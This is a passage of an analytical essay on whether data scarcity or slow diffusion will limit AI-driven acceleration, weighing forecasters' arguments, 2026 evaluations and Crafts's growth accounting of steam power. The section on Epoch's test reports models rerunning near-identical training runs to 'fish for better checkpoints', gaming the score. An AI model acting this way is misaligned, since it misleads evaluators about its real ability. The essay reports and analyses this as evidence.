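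The same arithmetic applies to data. Patel and Han's experiment, on the averaging used earlier, attributes 72% of the joint gain to better data. Suppose that $r$ was 1.5, and that past the human level each doubling of research brings only half as much improvement from data. Then

$$r = 1.5 \times (0.28 + 0.5 \times 0.72) = 0.96$$

which is just below the threshold. The inputs are too uncertain to make this a forecast, since the 72% comes from small models in one stage of training. But it does show that "harder by the same amount at every stage" is an assumption about $c$, and that the same evidence could as easily mean a lower $r$.

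Davidson's footnotes describe a case that points the other way, in which data has been getting gradually harder to improve for years as it approached the level of the best people. The past trend would then already include the slowdown, and progress could accelerate more than expected once data passes that level. He thinks a sudden change is more likely than a gradual one. He adds that the effect is probably small if software progress hasn't slowed in fields where the data is already close to expert level.

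### Reed and Patel on data that doesn't exist

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that automated research would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave online is the work itself, while people in most jobs have left only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games, and says that Claude writes compellingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

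If this is right, better algorithms have little data to learn from, and even a thousandfold gain in data efficiency doesn't help where there is none.

Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether its simulation of a job is accurate until it has done the job. Even in programming, according to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. An AI that improves itself against tests in a data centre might get better mainly at the tests. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they can buy it, so no simulator can work it out in advance.

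In an interview with Transformer, Reed extends the argument to AI research, which takes many skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as choosing which experiment to run, coordinating dozens of projects and operating huge computing clusters. Making the chips takes even more of these skills. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, their first attempt to use them would fail, and learning to use them would take longer still. Such small delays could add several years to the process.

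Dwarkesh Patel similarly predicts that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. People who expect a shortage of data to slow AI often cite self-driving cars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that while AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, self-driving cars, which also improve through repeated practice, have taken decades, because a car has to drive in real time and a mistake can kill someone.

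### How the two sides answer each other

Davidson replies to the "zero data" argument that the data could exist soon enough. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. An algorithm that learned as well as a person would need no more than that, and could learn from messy recordings because people can. Davidson and Reed both expect AI to need data from real work, but disagree about whether collecting and using it would take months or years. Reed's estimate is based on today's learning methods, while Davidson assumes automated research has already replaced them.

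Companies may also refuse to share their records. Davidson imagines three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, of which the third company takes $4 because no one else has its data. An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, so each has a reason to hold out for $4. Davidson still expects competition to end such hold-outs, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

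Self-driving cars needed data for two purposes, and a better algorithm helps with only one of them. It could greatly reduce the driving a car needs to learn, but not the driving a company needs to prove that the car is safe. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars do no worse, a company needs $n$ miles without a fatal crash, where

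$$e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad n \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

The same is true of testing medicines, and Transformer reports that both sides expect such delays. This is much less true of AI research. Many experiments on small models take hours or days, and a failed one hurts nobody. The developer also owns the workplace, so if AI is bad at some part of the job, the company can watch what goes wrong and build practice tasks for it. Reed concedes that coding is an exception and that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. The self-driving example is therefore a fairly weak argument that AI research will face similar delays, though it is a good one for the rest of the economy.

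Reed's objection is strongest for research judgement, because a researcher may make only a few large bets in a career and wait months for each result. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly argued that good judgement at a moving frontier has to come from few examples, so the loop may not take off until AI already learns about as efficiently as people. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research with the least data, even when AI could match them overall. That would keep the loop running, but its speed would depend on how fast those people can work.

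### Making better data as a job for AI

According to the Dwarkesh Podcast post on Patel and Han's experiment, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that improving data is itself research, and well suited to automation. Automated researchers, he said, could train models on different selections of data and see which selection worked best. If better data has driven most of the gains in AI, automating the work of improving it could make progress faster.

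The trials would take little compute. A developer could run about 200,000 trials the size of Patel and Han's largest with the compute that went into pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model. The results might not hold for large models, which seem to benefit less from strict filtering. Patel and Han add that choosing from a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains.

Greenblatt's point is therefore strongest for data quality and weakest for coverage, because sorting existing text can't supply examples of work that nobody recorded. But AI can also build new practice tasks, and Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could drive an explosion.

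Some direct evidence shows that AI can do this sort of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose both training methods and training data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. This was the easy case, because the agents had public tests to aim at. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks that includes building and filtering datasets, older models such as GPT-5 did fairly well on tasks that were mostly code but struggled with algorithms, where a small mistake can ruin the result.

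### The evidence of late 2026

Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method, the ability the scenario depends on. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Davidson lists a technique of this type among the promising ways to learn from less real-world data, so the task was close to what he expects automated researchers to do.

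Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reed's worry about aiming for the measure came true in this task, which had a clear score and needed no outside data.

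Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better than the older models but still fell short of the original. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up on it. This fits the paradigm tax, because the best result came from a technique that people had already written about. But Astra is also a stronger model, and the test can't show whether its score came from having seen the paper or from its greater ability. The models also seem to have had trouble carrying out an idea, since they fell short even though they had probably seen the method. A lack of writing about new techniques doesn't explain that.

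AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness, though from a very small sample. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own researchers rejected both results.

A month after Epoch's test, the non-profit evaluator METR published much more dramatic findings about AI that works alongside people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI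 in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because an assistant can save researchers a lot of time without being able to invent a method alone. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic had said in June, according to The Decoder, that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. So progress has already sped up by about as much as Davidson expected it to when AI matches human researchers, even though people still make the largest advances.

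METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence on whether a shortage of data will soon slow AI that does AI research, and it suggests not. But METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times and isn't confident in the conclusion, which is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

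A doubling of speed also doesn't show that $r$ is above 1, because better assistants could raise the speed once without making each new gain arrive sooner than the last. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so nobody has seen how the loop behaves on a fixed stock of chips.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. METR warns that these tests cover tasks that are easy to check. Developers can also make data most easily for such tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. Much of the acceleration may therefore be in kinds of work where data was never very scarce.

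## What the steam comparison implies for economic growth

Better AI speeds up economic growth only if people use it to produce more. People took most of a century to do this with steam. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured how much steam engines added to British growth and when, and his findings are among the best evidence for expecting AI's effects to be slow too.

### How much steam added to British growth

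Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of an economy among its causes. It assumes that output $Y$ depends on capital $K$ (machines, buildings and so on) and labour $L$:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

$A$ is total factor productivity, and its growth is the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain. If the owners of capital receive a share $s_K$ of national income, then

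$$\text{growth of } \frac{Y}{L} = s_K \times \text{growth of } \frac{K}{L} + \text{growth of } A$$

A new machine can raise output per worker in two ways. Workers get more machinery, which economists call capital deepening, and the same work costs less, which raises total factor productivity.

Crafts calculated both for steam engines in mines and factories. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, a saving of £3.9. By the end of that period, Britain had 9.659 million horsepower of steam, so the total saving was

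$$3.9 \times 9.659 \text{ million} \approx 37.7 \text{ million pounds a year}$$

This was 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05% for each of the forty years. Steam horsepower per worker also grew by 3.9% a year, and the owners of the engines received about 2.2% of national income. Capital deepening therefore added $0.022 \times 3.9\% \approx 0.09\%$ a year, for a total of 0.14%. Railways, which depended on steam, added more:

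| Period | Engines in mines and factories (% a year) | Railways (% a year) | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its largest effect on growth between 1850 and 1870, some 80 to 100 years after Watt patented the separate condenser. Its early effect was tiny because there was so little steam power. It only caught up with water power in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. A machine can't add much to growth while it accounts for such a small part of the economy, however impressive it is.

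Even at its peak, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth, less than the 0.68 points that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians counted a faster computer at the same price as a price cut, which Crafts estimates added a little under 0.2 points a year to the American figure. Without that, computers and telecommunications would have added about 0.5 points a year, still more than steam.

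But steam contributed for much longer. The yearly figures in the table add up to a rise of about 23% in output per worker over 150 years. The same calculation for American computing gives a rise of about 30% in less than thirty years, ending in 2001.

### Spillovers, and Britain without steam

These figures cover steam's benefits to the people who used it, but leave out spillovers, which are gains elsewhere in the economy that nobody paid the engine's makers or owners for. Spillovers can be large. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that electricity added 0.54% a year to American output per worker between 1899 and 1929, and that 0.24 points of this were spillovers from factories using wires instead of shafts to distribute power.

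Before 1850, steam seems to have had few spillovers. Inventors had designed the famous textile machines for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed cities such as Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Later spillovers were probably larger, because better engines gave factories smoother power and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Crafts didn't measure these spillovers. If they made up the same share of steam's contribution as they did of electricity's, steam's peak of 0.38% would become 0.68%. That would match the figure for computing, though computing's figure leaves out spillovers. It is therefore more certain that steam's effect came late than that it was smaller than computing's.

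Growth accounting also doesn't show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. It counts all the capital invested in engines and railways as part of steam's contribution, as if that capital would not otherwise have existed. An older method, social savings, assumes that investors would have found something else that paid equally well, so it counts only the fall in costs. By that method, steam's peak contribution is 0.20% a year instead of 0.38%. Crafts thinks many economists would choose an answer between the two. He cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

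The saving of £37.7 million is probably too high as well, because it assumes that people would have used 9.659 million horsepower even at the old price. As Jevons had argued, cheaper power created many new uses. Counting only the 1.67 million horsepower in use in 1870 gives a saving of £6.5 million, or 0.3% of GDP. The true gain lies between the two estimates.

### Why AI might spread slowly

Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, have a lot of room for improvement and become more valuable as people invent things to go with them. They tend to start slowly because those improvements and inventions take time.

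Crafts expected the same of AI, but sooner. Electricity took about 40 years to have a large effect on American productivity, half as long as steam took in Britain, and computing was faster still. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he attributes the shorter delays to better science, more research spending and more developed capital markets.

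Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that what mattered most about the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up progress in the long run. Growth at the time was still slow. British output per worker rose by a little under 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. AI could be another such method if it makes researchers more productive, and Crafts thought its largest effect might come from research. His history therefore supports a slow start for AI's effect on growth, but not a small effect in the end.

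Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. With electricity, the last stage took longest. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

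Their forecast depends on the premise that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that AI can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design.

One reply is that AI, unlike the steam engine, could help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a company's systems and put messy records in order. The political scientist Yascha Mounk offers another reply in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, his July 2026 interview with Narayanan for Persuasion. He suggests that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, so adoption would not have to wait for old companies to change.

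Narayanan answers with the example of software, where adoption has gone furthest. AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it. Delivery includes checking the software, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the writing instantly and nothing else changed, each engineer could do $1/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.5$ times as much, which is a large gain but far from full automation. The example is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because AI may learn to do more of the deciding and checking.

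Another explanation for slow growth is that the statistics don't capture the benefits at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers moves 50 of them from ordinary production to cleaning up its records and retraining staff for AI. Output falls by 5%, and so does measured productivity, because the statistics don't count most of what the 50 workers are building. When the firm starts to benefit from their work, output rises without any recorded investment, and the statistics then overstate the improvement in productivity.

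The J-curve argument assumes that this hidden investment is large and will pay off. But productivity would look just as weak if firms were wasting their money, so weak productivity alone can't support the argument. The evidence would have to come from firms, for example by showing that those that reorganised early eventually outperformed similar firms that did not.

### Why the gains might stay small

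In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. The calculation resembles Crafts's, because it multiplies a saving by the share of the economy that benefits:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.66\%$$

The first number is the share of economic activity, by value, in which Acemoglu expected firms to find AI profitable within the decade. The second is the average cost saving on that work. He then lowered the estimate to about 0.53% because early studies of AI had looked at tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right answer depends on context and there is often no clear measure of success to learn from. His lower figure therefore partly reflects a shortage of good data.

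The estimate depends on AI mainly making existing tasks cheaper, and on the share of such tasks growing slowly. One objection is that this leaves out the research that Crafts thought could matter most, and another is that both numbers come from studies of much weaker models. If AI could be used profitably for 20% of economic activity and saved 30% of the cost, the same calculation would give a 6% gain. The method allows for large gains, but its inputs need updating as AI improves.

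### Why AI might do what steam could not

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually change economies gradually. But he argues that if AI replaces human labour in most areas, the closest comparisons are the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, goes further. In Understanding AI's summary, AI reaches human level, rapidly improves itself and causes an extreme acceleration of economic growth.

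The growth formula shows why replacing labour would matter so much. Crafts gives capital a weight of 0.4 for nineteenth-century Britain. Doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same then raises output by a factor of only

$$2^{0.4} \approx 1.32$$

Each further doubling of machines raises output by the same 32%, so growth slows unless there are more workers or better technology. Steam engines did not remove this limit, because they replaced muscles, horses and water wheels, but factories still needed people to run them. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. An economy that added 20% more of these machines every year would grow by 20% a year, even if the technology never improved. If AI also did the research, $A$ would rise too, a possibility the previous section discusses.

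This argument requires AI to do nearly all work, and automating most of it may not be enough. Suppose machines take over half of all work, and that half and the rest are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 as in the earlier CES example. An unlimited supply of the automated half would then only double output, because the other half would limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that automated work becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

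Those who expect very fast growth can answer that AI will eventually do the remaining work too. This argument is logically sound, but it makes the forecast depend on the last and hardest tasks. Some of these, such as testing a drug on patients, are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

### How the scarcer input changes the forecast

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* finds that *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* differ over where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, researchers and AI systems develop superintelligence largely inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on people using AI in the real world and reporting what goes wrong.

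Which of these is right depends partly on whether data or algorithms are scarcer. Laboratories can invent better algorithms, but they have to collect accurate records of how an insurer settles claims or how a mechanic finds a fault. If every trade needs its own data, AI will spread from field to field, as steam did. In 1870, a hundred years after Watt's patent, almost half of Britain's steam power was still in mining and cotton, and farming and most services had hardly any.

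A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten industries of equal size would each produce 30% more with AI, and that each needs three years to adopt it:

- If AI reaches one industry at a time because someone has to collect the data for each, the economy gains about 0.9% a year for thirty years.
- If one efficient learner works in every industry at once, the economy gains about 9% a year for three years.

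Both cases end with the same gain, but only one would stand out in the statistics. In practice, people can collect data for several industries at once, so even if each field strictly needs its own data, the process need not take thirty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough algorithm will make learning efficient everywhere, since learning from a few examples in a prompt works only for some tasks. They also think AI may have to learn complex work separately in each organisation, because much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and companies don't want to share private data. If so, AI will spread even more like steam, since every mill had to buy and install its own engine.

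Data, unlike coal, is nonrival. Once a developer has good data on bookkeeping, thousands of firms can use the resulting model, whereas spreading steam power meant building thousands of engines. How closely AI follows the pattern of steam therefore depends on how much of a trade's knowledge is common to all its firms.

Programming is the clearest example of uneven adoption so far. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* argues that AI has transformed the industry that built it but has changed little for most other people. This is what we would expect if AI needed separate data for each field, because programmers put so much of their work online. But software companies also adopt new software quickly, and programs can check much of their work, so a shortage of data in other fields only partly explains the gap.

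Better algorithms would remove the wait for data, which could be most of the delay in adopting AI in bookkeeping but a small part of it in medicine. An AI that could learn from less data would still need testing, as self-driving cars do, and a bank would still have to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

Crafts noted that steam also had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and steady improvement in computer chips. A horsepower in a Manchester mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell fivefold over the next eighty years, to £4.0 in 1910. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of computing falls fivefold in about four years, before counting any improvement in software.

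This is a strong objection to using steam's timetable for AI, since by Crafts's account steam spread slowly largely because it stayed expensive for so long. The objection is weaker where cost is not the main obstacle, as in a factory that has no usable repair records and so would gain little from cheaper chips.

### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

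Forecasts of the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that there has been none. So most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but not how quickly it would change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts this, but so does the view that very fast growth will come later, so the evidence doesn't yet favor either view.

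Official productivity figures show no clear acceleration. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and 1.9% in the year before that, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). Quarterly figures look more dramatic but vary too much to be useful. The annualised rate was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated 2.8% for the next quarter.

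Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That 0.7-point difference is about as large as computing's contribution from 1974 to 1990. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released, and the period includes the pandemic, so AI can't explain most of the increase.

These statistics can't test Acemoglu's estimate either. An extra 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07% a year, while the government revised a single quarter in 2026 by 0.7 points at an annual rate. The inputs to his calculation are easier to check. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Acemoglu had allowed for 4.6% after a decade. Replacing his 4.6% with 5.7%, with the same saving on each task, would raise the gain to about 0.8%. The two percentages don't measure quite the same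 thing, because using AI for a task doesn't always make it cheaper. Still, adoption has clearly been faster than Acemoglu assumed, and his estimate now looks too low.

Surveys of companies give very different pictures depending on the question:

| Survey or report | Finding |
|---|---|
| Figures in Fortune, October 2026 | Almost 90% of companies use AI, but 6% see results |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 37% of respondents say AI adds to operating profit |
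| Wharton, 2025 | About 75% of executives report positive returns on AI |
| PwC's latest workforce survey | 14% of workers use generative AI daily, and 6% use AI agents |

The Fortune figures are from Gordon (2026), *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, and the McKinsey figure is from Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reports the Wharton study, and Business Standard reports the PwC survey. "Results" can mean anything from a time saving to a higher profit for the whole company, so the answers don't necessarily conflict. All of them show that many more companies have AI than have changed much because of it. Mint lists limited and messy data among the reasons, along with resistance to change and worries about privacy.

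If AI replaces labour in general, the share of income that goes to workers should fall. Crafts finds that this share rose slightly in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. In American business it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling in rich countries for decades before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is already replacing labour.

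Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, because people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI programs. The professionals went from a clear lead of about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to a lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The prediction has not failed yet, but it is close to being tested, and it will fail if AI keeps improving at anything like that rate.

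AI differs most from early steam in its revenue. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may prove too high.

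AI revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of an American economy of more than $30 trillion, close to the 0.4% of British income that went to the owners of steam engines between 1800 and 1830. The comparison is rough, because AI companies sell to the whole world and spend much of their revenue on chips and electricity. But the steam engine owners' share took most of a century to rise from 0.4% to 2.2%, while AI revenue would reach 2.2% in about three years if it doubled annually.
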